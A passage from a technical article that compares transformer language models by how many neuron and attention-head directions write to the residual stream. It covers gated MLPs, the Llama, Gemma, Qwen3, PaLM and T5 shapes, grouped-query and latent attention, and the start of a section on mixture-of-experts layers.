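McCormick uses the same method to count 494,000 neurons in Llama 3 8B, which has gated MLPs. The published configuration has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total, so McCormick's figure is probably an error.

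### The 8/3 rule

Writing d for d_model, a plain MLP layer with 4d neurons has 2 × d × 4d = 8d² weights. A gated layer has three matrices, which programmers call the gate, up and down projections, and 3 × d × d_ff weights. Setting the two counts equal gives

d_ff = 8d / 3

or about 2.67 times the width of the stream. With full-width heads, the per-layer ratio becomes 1 + 8/3 = 11/3, about 3.67 instead of 5. The 5L rule turns into 11L/3.

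Shazeer reduced d_ff in this way to make the comparison fair. The experiments used T5, a Google model with a width of 768 and a separate encoder and decoder of 12 layers each. The plain version had 3,072 neurons per layer and the gated versions had 2,048, which lowers the encoder's ratio from 60 to 44. After 524,288 training steps, the loss on held-out text was 1.677 for the plain model, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU, which uses GELU in place of Swish. The losses from repeated shorter runs of the same design had a standard deviation of at most 0.01, so the gain is unlikely to be noise. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found a similar gain in models with 223 million parameters, where SwiGLU reached a loss of 1.806 and the plain transformer 1.865.

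In these tests, a layer with a third fewer neurons did better because each neuron could compute more. It is less clear why multiplication helps so much. Shazeer offered no explanation beyond "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood, and proposes one based on how gating affects training.

The 8/3 rule remains a common way to match the sizes of gated and plain MLPs. *More Expressive Feedforward Layers* (2026), for example, uses 8d/3 for gated layers and 4d for plain ones in its small Llama-style models. But gating doesn't require this ratio. Google's PaLM used SwiGLU with an expansion ratio of four, which made its MLP larger than the 8/3 rule would have.

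### Ratios from Llama 1 to Llama 3

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists the depth, width (d) and number of heads of the four Llama 1 models. For the MLP width, it gives only a formula, two thirds of 4d instead of PaLM's 4d. The exact values are in a Hugging Face script that converts the released weights to another format. An older version of the script calculates them by rounding 8d/3 up to a multiple of 256. The 7B model has a width of 4,096, so 8d/3 is 10,922.7, which rounds up to 11,008. This raises the model's oversubscription ratio from 117.3 to 118.

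Later Llama models multiply the two-thirds figure by another factor before rounding, according to the documentation of Smile, a machine-learning library with its own version of Llama. *LLM Architecture*, a set of notes on Llama's code, gives this factor as 1.5 for Llama 3.2 1B. Since 8/3 × 1.5 = 4, this gated model has the same expansion ratio as GPT-2 and a per-layer ratio of 5.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) kept the Llama 1 shapes for the 7B and 13B models, so their ratios are unchanged, and gave the 70B model a wider MLP. The configurations of the three largest Llama 3 models come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Those of the two Llama 3.2 models come from *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), which reports experiments on them.

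| Model | Layers | d_model | d_ff | MLP expansion ratio | Per-layer ratio | Whole-model ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 11,008 | 2.69 | 3.69 | 118 |
| Llama 1 13B | 40 | 5,120 | 13,824 | 2.70 | 3.70 | 148 |
| Llama 1 33B | 60 | 6,656 | 17,920 | 2.69 | 3.69 | 221.5 |
| Llama 1 65B | 80 | 8,192 | 22,016 | 2.69 | 3.69 | 295 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 28,672 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 360 |
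| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 144 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 28,672 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 360 |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 535.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 3,072 | 8,192 | 2.67 | 3.67 | 102.7 |

In all ten models, the combined width of the attention heads equals the width of the residual stream. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not list head size with the models' other settings, but *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run these models, gives 128 for both the 70B and the 405B model. The 70B model has 64 heads and the 405B model has 128, so their combined widths are 64 × 128 = 8,192 and 128 × 128 = 16,384, the same as their stream widths.

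Llama 3 405B has a higher oversubscription ratio than GPT-3, 535.5 compared with 480, because it has 30 more layers, although each layer writes less relative to the width of the residual stream. With GPT-3's MLP expansion ratio of four, Llama 3 405B would have an oversubscription ratio of 630.

### Three models with 80 layers and a width of 8,192

Chinchilla, Llama 1 65B and Llama 2 70B differ only in their MLP numbers in this calculation, so comparing them isolates the effect of the MLP. The table gives totals over all 80 layers as multiples of d_model, except in the single-layer rows.

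| | Chinchilla | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP type | plain | gated | gated |
| Neurons per layer | 32,768 | 22,016 | 28,672 |
| MLP weights per layer | 537 million | 541 million | 705 million |
| Written by heads | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Written by neurons | 320 | 215 | 280 |
| Oversubscription ratio | 400 | 295 | 360 |
| Read by MLP layers | 320 | 430 | 560 |

Chinchilla and Llama 1 65B have MLP layers of almost the same size, within 1%, but Chinchilla divides the weights among 10,752 more neurons per layer. Llama 2 70B's designers used the parameters they saved on attention to enlarge the MLP, giving it 30% more neurons and weights than Llama 1 65B's. This closes most of the gap between Llama 1 65B's ratio and Chinchilla's.

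Llama 1 65B has a lower ratio than Chinchilla, but it scored higher on all five common-sense reasoning tests for which Touvron, Lavril and colleagues list both models' results. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 84.2 to Chinchilla's 80.8. It was a few points behind on MMLU, possibly because its training data contained fewer books and academic papers. Both models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, but they also differ in their data and in how they encode positions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratio.

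### Gating adds reads and removes writes

The oversubscription ratio counts only the directions a layer writes along, so it leaves out the extra directions a gated MLP reads along. Each direction takes d_model weights, whether the layer reads or writes along it. A plain MLP with 4 × d_model neurons reads along 4 × d_model directions and writes along the same number. A gated MLP under the 8/3 rule reads along 16/3 × d_model directions and writes along 8/3 × d_model. Both total 8 × d_model because the two layers have the same number of weights, but the gated MLP has two read directions for each write direction instead of one.

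With Llama 1's rounding, the MLP's read side is 5.4 times d_model and its write side is 2.7 times. In Llama 2 70B, each MLP layer's read side is 7 times d_model, nearly twice Chinchilla's, but its write side is smaller than Chinchilla's.

Interference arises when a layer reads from the residual stream, so it matters that each gated neuron has two reading directions. Between any two MLP layers of Chinchilla there are 32,768 × 32,768, or about 1.07 billion, pairs of a writing direction and a reading direction. In Llama 1 65B there are 22,016 × 44,032, or about 0.97 billion. Llama 1 65B therefore has about a third fewer neurons per layer than Chinchilla, but only about a tenth fewer pairs in which one neuron's output could disturb another's input.

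The multiplication also changes what a disturbance does. Suppose the correct readings are a for the gate, after the Swish function, and b for the up direction, and that interference adds small errors ε and δ. The activation becomes

(a + ε)(b + δ) = ab + aδ + bε + εδ

A gated MLP multiplies the gate and up readings, so an error in one is scaled by the other. If the gate value is close to zero, an error in the up reading has almost no effect. If both readings are large, both errors are scaled up. Gating could therefore filter interference on some tokens and amplify it on others, and the trained weights determine which happens more often.

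### Very wide MLPs, and a doubled entry for Gemma

Some gated models have far wider MLPs than the 8/3 rule gives. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B has 11,008 neurons per layer, the same number as Llama 1 7B, but its stream is only 2,048 wide, half the width of Llama's. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists it with 36 layers and 16 heads. The heads have size 128, so the oversubscription ratio is 36 × (2,048 + 11,008) / 2,048 = 229.5, nearly double that of the larger Llama model.

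Google's first Gemma models have even higher expansion ratios, though not as high as their published table suggests. *Gemma* (2024) lists "feedforward hidden dims" of 32,768 for the 2B model and 49,152 for the 7B model. The streams are 2,048 and 3,072 wide, so both ratios would be 16.

The parameter counts in the same paper rule that out. The 2B model has 18 layers, each with eight query heads of size 256 and a single key head and value head. Assume that its gated MLP really has 16,384 neurons, half the listed number. Then each layer has:

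- 9,437,184 attention weights;
- 3 × 2,048 × 16,384 = 100,663,296 MLP weights;
- 4,096 scale parameters for the two normalisations.

Eighteen such layers and a final normalisation with 2,048 parameters add up to 1,981,884,416, exactly the number of non-embedding parameters that *Gemma* reports. With 32,768 neurons per layer, the total would be about 3.79 billion. The 7B model's total also matches exactly, at 7,751,248,896 parameters, if it has 24,576 neurons per layer.

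The table evidently adds the widths of the gate and up projections together. Its figure is therefore the number of directions the MLP reads, which is twice the number of neurons. Anyone who takes it for d_ff will overstate the ratio by almost as much:

| Model | Listed hidden dims | Actual d_ff | Correct ratio | Ratio with the listed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 32,768 | 16,384 | 162 | 306 |
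| Gemma 7B | 49,152 | 24,576 | 261.3 | 485.3 |

On the mistaken reading, Gemma 7B would have a higher ratio than GPT-3, with less than a third of its layers. Even the correct figure is more than twice that of Llama 1 7B. The actual expansion ratio is 8 in both Gemma models. (The 7B model's heads are also wider than its stream, at 16 × 256 = 4,096, which the ratio includes.)

### Experiments that change the MLP's width

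Published models differ in too many ways to show how MLP expansion affects quality. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (Bian, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests this by training more than 200 Llama-style models. At each scale, the models have the same number of layers and parameters but differ in stream width and in how parameters are split between MLP and attention.

Three of Bian and colleagues' models with 80 million parameters have 12 layers and the same ratio of MLP to attention parameters, 2.4, but widths of 384, 768 and 1,536. Their oversubscription ratios are 192, 48 and 12. Each doubling of the width divides the ratio by four, because each writing direction needs twice as many weights, which leaves room for half as many directions in a stream with twice the dimensions. Bian and colleagues found that loss follows a U-shaped curve as width changes and is lowest near the middle of these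 three widths.

Loss also follows a U-shaped curve as the ratio of MLP to attention parameters changes. For a model with a billion parameters, their fitted formula puts the best ratio at almost one to one, compared with 4.8 to one in Llama 3.2 1B. They built Panda-1B on this basis, and designed Surefire-1B to run fast while matching the loss of the Llama shape. All three models have 16 layers and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The head output width given here for Surefire is derived from its listed parameter split.

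| Model | d_model | Head output width | d_ff | MLP expansion ratio | Whole-model ratio | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B shape | 2,048 | 2,048 | 8,192 | 4.0 | 80 | 2.803 |
| Surefire-1B | 2,560 | 2,304 | 6,144 | 2.4 | 52.8 | 2.804 |
| Panda-1B | 2,560 | 4,608 | 4,096 | 1.6 | 54.4 | 2.782 |

Panda-1B has half as many neurons as the Llama shape, but its loss is lower and its average accuracy on nine tests is higher (57.0%, compared with 54.9%). The lower oversubscription ratio may not be the reason, since Surefire-1B has an even lower ratio and its loss is no lower than the Llama shape's.

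The fitted formula instead attributes most of the improvement to the split. According to its coefficients, moving from Llama's split to Panda's should reduce loss by about 1.2%, and moving from Llama's width to Panda's should reduce it by less than 0.1%. The measured improvement from both changes together was 0.7%. The split has little effect on the ratio, because a neuron uses about as many weights as one dimension of a head's result. Another of their billion-parameter models keeps Llama's width of 2,048 but has 72 heads and 5,760 neurons per layer, and its ratio is 81, almost the same as Llama's 80. The change in width therefore explains most of Panda's lower ratio but, according to the formula, little of its lower loss.

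Liao, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Shape Convention of Transformer Language Models*, also found that the expansion ratio had little effect on quality. They trained gated models with 403 million parameters, reducing the ratio from the usual four and widening the stream to compensate. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, changed by amounts such as +0.36% and −0.95%. The standard model needed the least training compute.

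In one variant of this experiment, they froze the unembedding matrix so that widening the stream would not add trained parameters to the output layer. A model with width 1,408 and an expansion ratio of 1.5 consistently had a lower loss than one with width 1,024 and an expansion ratio of 4. Both models have 24 layers, so their oversubscription ratios are 60 and 120, respectively.

Liao and colleagues mainly propose a different arrangement of the neurons. An hourglass MLP replaces one wide MLP layer with several narrow ones in a row, each adding its output to the stream before the next one reads it. In models of width 768 with 12 layers, they divided the usual 3,072 neurons per layer into 5, 6, 8 or 10 groups, dropping two neurons per layer where the division was uneven. The number of writers barely changes, and the ratio stays at 60. Perplexity still fell from 43.19 to between 42.16 and 42.61.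 Each group can use what earlier groups in the same layer have written, an advantage that a count of writers does not measure. The gain is small, and all the training runs used the same random seed.

At 906 million parameters, the hourglass model has fewer layers and a much wider stream than the conventional model. The conventional model has 24 layers of width 1,536 and a ratio of 120. The hourglass model has 12 layers of width 2,496, each with four groups of 2,016 neurons and heads with a total output width of 1,536, so its ratio is 12 × (1,536 + 8,064) / 2,496, or about 46. Perplexity was 26.00 for the conventional model and 26.06 for the hourglass model. A conventional model of the same size with only 12 layers did worse, at 26.85, so the hourglass design seems to have made up for most of the lost depth. At 3 billion parameters, the ratio fell from 103 to 72, perplexity rose by 0.83%,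 and average accuracy on other tests was practically unchanged, at 0.628 compared with 0.626.

*Non-Expanding Gated Continued Fraction Architecture for Feedforward Layers in Language Models* (November 2026) describes a layer without expansion, in which the gated part has only as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Their activations feed a set of "ladders", functions in the form of continued fractions, and a final matrix maps the ladders' outputs back to the stream. The paper argues that these functions benefit from the sparse activations that gating produces but do not need the extra width, and it reports significant parameter savings. The number of writing directions in such a layer equals the number of ladders rather than d_ff, and the designer can choose it freely.

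## Head count, head size and grouped-query attention

Transformers usually divide d_model evenly among the heads, so changing the number of heads doesn't change the oversubscription ratio. The heads' contribution to the per-layer ratio differs from 1 only when head count and head size are chosen independently of d_model, as in PaLM 540B, Qwen3-32B and T5-11B. In these models, the combined output width of the heads ranges from two thirds of d_model to 16 times d_model.

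### Dividing the same width differently

Head count can affect quality even when it doesn't change the oversubscription ratio. In *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-Large, a Google model with 24 layers of width 1,024, with 8, 16 and 32 heads per layer. All three versions have 336 million parameters and an oversubscription ratio of 120. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, the score fell slightly as the heads got smaller, from 90.89 with 8 heads to 90.61 with 16 and 90.45 with 32.

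Their explanation is that a small head cannot produce every pattern of attention. A head's scores are dot products of queries and keys, so for a text of n tokens, the n × n table of scores has rank at most d_head. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that a head at least as large as n can produce any pattern of positive weights if the tokens' vectors are linearly independent, and that a smaller head sometimes cannot.

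The effect can be much larger on long texts. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters in which one layer in four attends to the whole text. Those layers had 32 heads of 128, 16 heads of 256 or 8 heads of 512, each totaling 4,096. On RULER, a benchmark for finding information in long texts, the models scored 35.9, 36.7 and 50.9 after long-context training. Their average scores on short tasks, measured after fine-tuning, were nearly the same (49.7, 48.6 and 50.5). Each design was trained only once at this size. Smaller models, with three runs per design, ranked in the same order, but their scores varied a lot between runs.

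Tokui and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the residual stream, roughly the number of dimensions along which its vectors vary appreciably. In the middle layers, it was generally higher in models with wide heads. These models have the same oversubscription ratio as the others, so the ratio does not reflect this difference in how they use the stream.

Two of their small models use a different size for values than for queries and keys. Only the value size counts towards the head output width, because a head's result is an average of values. Both models have 8 heads. The first has keys of 512 and values of 128, for an output width of 1,024, while the second has keys of 128 and values of 512, for a width of 4,096. The first model scored higher, 37.8 to 31.3. In these models, the heads' ability to choose the right tokens seems to have limited performance more than the amount they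 could write.

The product of head count and head size also largely determines how much compute attention needs, according to *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025). Designers can therefore trade head count for head size with little change in compute, but raising the product above d_model requires more.

### PaLM, Qwen3 and T5

PaLM 540B, a Google model from 2022, has narrow attention for its size. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) lists 118 layers, a width of 18,432, 73,728 MLP neurons and 48 heads of 256. Together the heads have 48 × 256 = 12,288 dimensions, two thirds of d_model. The per-layer ratio is (12,288 + 73,728) / 18,432 = 4.67, and the whole-model ratio is 550.7, compared with 590 under the 5L rule. These values give 535.6 billion parameters in the layers, which leaves a plausible 4 to 5 billion for the embeddings.

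The same model can appear with different head counts. Pope and colleagues padded PaLM from 48 heads to 64 to spread it over 64 or more chips, which added 18 billion parameters. The added heads are there to fit the hardware and should write nothing to the stream, but counting them would raise the ratio to 576.9.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models all use a head size of 128. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists the layer counts, widths and head counts of the six dense models. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same 64 layers and 64 query heads for the largest, Qwen3-32B. Its heads have a combined width of 64 × 128 = 8,192, which is 1.6 times its d_model of 5,120. The published configuration files give the MLP widths, such as 25,600 neurons per layer for the 32B model, and using these values gives the correct parameter count for all six models.

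T5-11B is far outside this range. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 models, describes 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers with a d_model of 1,024. Each attention layer has 128 heads of dimension 128, so their combined width is 16 times d_model. Each feed-forward layer has 65,536 neurons, or 64 times d_model.

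| Model | Layers | d_model | Heads × size | Head output width / d_model | MLP expansion ratio | Per-layer ratio | Whole-model ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 118 | 18,432 | 48 × 256 | 0.67 | 4 | 4.67 | 550.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 1,024 | 16 × 128 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 140 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 16 × 128 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 112 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2,560 | 32 × 128 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 194.4 |
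| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 32 × 128 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 144 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 5,120 | 40 × 128 | 1 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 176 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 5,120 | 64 × 128 | 1.6 | 5 | 6.6 | 422.4 |
| T5-3B, encoder | 24 | 1,024 | 32 × 128 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 480 |
| T5-11B, encoder | 24 | 1,024 | 128 × 128 | 16 | 64 | 80 | 1,920 |

T5-11B's encoder has four times GPT-3's total ratio with a quarter of the layers. The decoder has a separate residual stream, and each of its layers has a second set of heads that read from the encoder. This brings the decoder's ratio to 96 per layer and 2,304 in total. Despite these high ratios, T5-11B performed best overall among the T5 models, and the T5 family set records on 18 of 24 language tasks.

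Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 both have a per-layer ratio of 5, but relative to residual stream width, Qwen3-0.6B has twice the head output width and three quarters of the MLP width. A layer with a ratio of 5 is therefore not necessarily conventional.

### The argument against heads wider than the stream

Wies, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Which Transformer architecture fits my data?*, argue that a shape like T5-11B's wastes parameters because, once the head output width reaches d_model, using extra parameters to widen the stream helps more than using them to add heads.

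The proof covers a simplified transformer with no MLP layers and no softmax, so the raw dot products serve as attention weights. To justify removing the MLPs, the paper cites a network that did all of its attention before any MLP computation and performed about as well as an ordinary one. To justify removing the softmax, it cites studies in which attention weights were a poor guide to a model's predictions.

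The proof uses separation rank, which measures how complex a relationship a function can express between the two halves of a text. For halves A and B, it is the smallest number of terms needed to write the function as a sum in which each term multiplies a function of A alone by a function of B alone. If the halves are single numbers a and b, the function ab has rank 1, and (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² has rank 3. A probability with rank 1 treats the two halves as independent, so a model limited to rank 1 could not take into account whether they fit together.

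The upper bound on the rank comes from counting:

1. An attention layer multiplies queries by keys and the results by values. All three are linear in the stream, so the layer's output is a polynomial of degree 3 in the numbers it reads.
2. Stacking L layers gives a polynomial of degree 3^L.
3. Each single product of variables in a polynomial has separation rank 1, so the rank of the whole cannot exceed the number of different products.
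4. That number depends on the degree and on how many independent variables there are. A more careful count shows that, for this purpose, the effective number of variables grows with the width of the stream and not with the length of the text.

The logarithm of the separation rank can therefore grow no faster than L × d_model, apart from logarithmic factors. (If the embedding matrix has rank below d_model, that rank replaces d_model, but language models usually have vocabularies much larger than their width.) Neither head count nor head size appears in the bound. Extra heads add polynomials of the same degree in the same variables, and the sum is still such a polynomial. A wider stream raises the bound because it adds variables.

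Wies and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for networks of realistic depth, but they unrealistically assume unlimited text length.

The theorem is weaker than the recommendation because it limits one measure of expressiveness and does not establish how close a trained model comes to that limit. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that, for a given number of heads, a layer whose head output width exceeds d_model can compute functions that no layer with full-width heads can. The two results are compatible because extra head width can enlarge the set of possible functions without raising the limit on separation rank. The bound also doesn't cover T5-11B's MLP neurons, which account for four fifths of its encoder's ratio, because the simplified model has no MLPs.

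### Experiments with wide heads

The stronger case comes from experiments on ordinary decoder-only transformers, with MLPs and softmax included. Wies and colleagues trained models of 30 to 70 million parameters in which the heads' total output was 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times d_model. They kept the head size fixed and added heads, so at a given parameter count, models with a higher ratio had a narrower residual stream. For each setting they tried 12, 18 and 24 layers and used the best result.

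Loss rose with each increase in the attention heads' combined width relative to d_model. A model whose combined head width equaled d_model needed about 75% of the parameters to match one at 4 times d_model, the ratio in T5-3B, and about 55% to match one at 16 times, the ratio in T5-11B. The paper projects that T5-11B could have performed as well with about 6 billion parameters.

That projection extrapolates far, from 70 million parameters to 11 billion and from decoder-only models to one with an encoder. T5-11B also has 57% of its layer weights in MLPs, which its designers enlarged because their chips were most efficient at large matrix multiplications. Google's revised T5.1.1 models have widths of about 2,000 and 4,000 instead of 1,024, and the combined width of their heads matches the model width, as Wies and colleagues would recommend. But the revision also introduced gated MLPs, so it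 does not test the argument in isolation.

The earlier BERT experiments suggest the opposite. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with a width of only 512 and 32 heads of 128, so the combined width of its heads is 8 times d_model. Its 319 million parameters imply 4,096 neurons per layer, which gives a ratio of 24 × (4,096 + 4,096) / 512 = 384. The model scored 90.95 on SQuAD, slightly better than BERT-Large with its usual 16 heads of 64.

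Much of that advantage probably came from head size, since BERT-Large with 8 heads also has heads of size 128 and its score of 90.89 is practically the same. But a model with half the stream width and more than three times the oversubscription ratio matched this BERT-Large with 5% fewer parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the large penalty that Wies and colleagues found. One study measured SQuAD performance after fine-tuning and the other measured loss on ordinary text, which may explain some of the disagreement.

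Later designs have mostly kept the combined width of their attention heads close to d_model, though some exceed it. The combined width is 1.33 times d_model in Gemma 7B and up to 2 times in Qwen3. Panda-1B, at 1.8 times d_model, had a lower loss than a Llama-shaped model of the same size. These results are evidence against a strict rule that any ratio above 1 is wasteful, but the ratios are far too low to justify a factor of 16.

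Wide heads also need fewer weights with grouped-query attention. In ordinary attention, each additional dimension of head output needs d_model weights in each of the query, key, value and output matrices. Qwen3-32B has 64 query heads but only 8 key and 8 value heads. Its attention therefore uses 94 million weights per layer, fewer than the 105 million that ordinary attention would need with a combined head output of width d_model, even though Qwen3-32B's combined head output is 1.6 times that width.

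### How grouped-query attention works

Qwen3-32B uses grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory. To generate each new token, a model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the software caches them. Pope and colleagues calculate that when a model with more than 500 billion parameters and ordinary attention processes 512 texts of 2,048 tokens at once, the cache would take up 3 terabytes, three times as much as the model itself.

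PaLM uses multi-query attention, the extreme form of grouped-query attention, in which all 48 query heads share one key head and one value head. This allowed contexts of up to 10,700 tokens when processing 512 texts at once on 64 chips, compared with 330 for a version with ordinary attention.

Llama 2 70B has a stream 8,192 wide, and each layer has 64 query heads, 8 key heads and 8 value heads, all of size 128. An attention layer works as follows:

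1. It computes 64 separate queries from the current token's stream, 8,192 numbers in all.
2. For each token it attends to, it has only 8 keys and 8 values, or 1,024 numbers of each.
3. Query heads 1 to 8 use the first key and value, heads 9 to 16 use the second, and so on.
4. Each head compares its own query with the shared keys, so the eight heads in a group can still attend to different tokens.
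5. Each head averages the shared values with its own weights, which gives it its own result vector of 128 numbers.
6. Each head's own strip of the output matrix maps its result into the stream.

Grouped-query attention (GQA) removes key and value heads but no query heads, and each query head produces one result vector. In Llama 2 70B, the output matrix therefore still receives 64 × 128 = 8,192 numbers, which equals d_model. Sharing key and value heads does not by itself change the model's oversubscription ratio of 360.

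GQA changes only the read side. With ordinary attention, the queries, keys and values would each read along 8,192 directions, or 3 times d_model in total. With GQA, the queries still read along 8,192, but the keys and values read along 1,024 each, for a total of 10,240, or 1.25 times d_model. Adding the MLP's 7 gives a read-side ratio of 8.25 per layer, down from 10.

### How much one token can supply

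GQA also limits what a layer can write when all its heads attend to the same token. Suppose all 64 heads in a layer of Llama 2 70B put their full weight on one earlier token. That token has only 8 value vectors of 128 numbers each, so the eight heads in each group return identical outputs. The stacked vector has 8,192 entries but only 1,024 independent numbers, each appearing eight times. The layer's write therefore lies in a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions, an eighth of the stream's width.

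When the heads in a group attend to different tokens, their outputs can differ. Eight tokens can supply 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 numbers, enough in principle to fill the head output width. The attention weights also vary with the text, so even two tokens can produce many mixtures.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 8 key heads and 8 value heads for all three model sizes. Each token therefore supplies 1,024 value components per layer in both the 8B and 405B models, although the combined output of the attention heads is four times as wide in the 405B model.

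| Model | Query heads | Value heads | Head output width | Value numbers per source token | Query, key and value reads / d_model | The same with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 48 | 1 | 12,288 | 256 | 0.69 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64 | 8 | 8,192 | 1,024 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Llama 3 405B | 128 | 8 | 16,384 | 1,024 | 1.125 | 3 |
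| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 8 | 8,192 | 1,024 | 2 | 4.8 |

How often this matters depends on which tokens trained heads attend to. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traces attention heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. When the model answers a question about a picture, some heads at the token just before the answer attend to a word in the question, while others attend to the matching region of the image. Heads at one token can therefore draw on different sources, but filling the whole width in Llama 2 70B would require them to attend to at least eight different tokens within a single layer.

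### Where the saved weights go

GQA can still raise the ratio indirectly, because designers can spend the weights they save on more writers. With g query heads for each key and value head, and full-width heads, the key and value matrices shrink by

2 × d_model² × (1 − 1/g)

weights per layer. A gated neuron needs 3 × d_model weights, so the saving pays for 2/3 × d_model × (1 − 1/g) additional neurons. The per-layer ratio can therefore rise by up to 2/3 with no change in the layer's size.

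In Llama 2 70B, g is 8 and GQA saves 117 million weights per layer, enough for about 4,779 neurons. Adding these to Llama 1 65B's 22,016 neurons per layer would raise the whole-model ratio from 295 to about 342. Llama 2 70B has 6,656 more neurons per layer than Llama 1 65B, so GQA's savings offset about 72% of the increase, and the rest made the model larger.

Touvron and colleagues describe the experiment behind this choice in an appendix to the Llama 2 paper. They trained three models of about 30 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each, one with ordinary attention, one with GQA using 8 key and value heads, and one with multi-query attention. To keep the sizes similar, they widened the MLP by a factor of 1.3 for GQA and 1.33 for multi-query attention. If the model with ordinary attention had Llama 1's proportions, its per-layer ratio was about 3.7, and the ratios were about 4.5 for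 GQA and about 4.6 for multi-query attention.

| Test | Ordinary attention | GQA | Multi-query attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 75.1 | 75.4 | 74.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.2 | 72.1 | 71.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.0 | 42.5 | 41.9 |
| MMLU | 28.0 | 26.9 | 26.5 |

GQA performed about as well as ordinary attention on most tasks and better than multi-query attention on average. The MMLU scores mean little, since guessing would give 25%. Touvron and colleagues chose GQA for the 34B and 70B models because of these results and because it was easier to run across eight chips.

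The experiment shows that the combined changes work, but not what either does alone. The extra neurons may have made up for some loss from sharing keys and values. The widening also added more weights than the sharing saved. With Llama 1's proportions, widening factors of 1.3 and 1.33 leave each layer about 6% larger than the baseline's.

Pope and colleagues describe another way to use the weights that multi-query attention saves, which is to make the heads larger. When they built a version of PaLM with ordinary attention for comparison, they had to halve the head size from 256 to 128 to keep the number of attention weights the same. In that version, the heads' combined output width is a third of d_model and the ratio is 511.3. PaLM with multi-query attention has twice that output width and a ratio of 550.7.

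### Latent attention

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the cache differently. Every head has its own keys and values, but the layer computes them all from one short vector per token, called the latent. The cache holds only the latent and a small additional key that encodes position.

DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small model with this design, has a stream 2,048 wide and a latent of 512 numbers. According to *Positions Are Not Facts*, once the software has expanded the latent, each of the 27 layers has 16 key heads of 192 and 16 value heads of 128. The value size determines the head output width, which is 16 × 128 = 2,048, equal to d_model. Using the key size by mistake would give 1.5 times d_model.

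If all 16 heads attend to a single token, they produce 16 different vectors, whereas heads in the same GQA group would produce identical ones. But all 16 vectors are linear functions of the same 512 numbers, so the layer's write again lies in a subspace with at most a quarter of the stream's dimensions. Four tokens could in principle supply enough numbers to fill the stream.

The queries read 16 × 192 = 3,072 directions from the residual stream, the latent reads 512, and the positional key reads 64. The total is 1.78 times d_model. It would be 4 times d_model if each head read its own keys and values directly from the stream.

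## Mixture-of-experts models: neurons stored and neurons used

All the models so far run every neuron for every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead replaces the single MLP in a layer with many MLPs, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. It therefore has two ratios, a stored ratio based on all the neurons in the weights and an active ratio based only on those in the experts chosen for one token. In the largest recent models, the stored ratio is 15 to 40 times the active one.

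### How an expert layer works

Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral AI, has a simple version of the design. As Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Mixtral of Experts*, each layer has ordinary attention and eight experts, and each expert is a gated MLP like Llama's. For each token, the layer works as follows:

1. A small matrix, the router, multiplies the token's normalised stream and produces eight scores, one per expert.
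2. The layer keeps the two highest scores and drops the other six.
3. A softmax turns the two scores into weights. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, become 0.73 and 0.27.
4. The two chosen experts each process the same copy of the stream.
5. The layer multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds both results to the stream.

The router's weight changes how much an expert writes, but not the directions it writes along. If an expert has weight g, a neuron in it with activation n_u adds g × n_u × w_u to the stream, which is still a multiple of the fixed vector w_u. Neurons in experts therefore count the same way as any others.

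### Mixtral's two ratios

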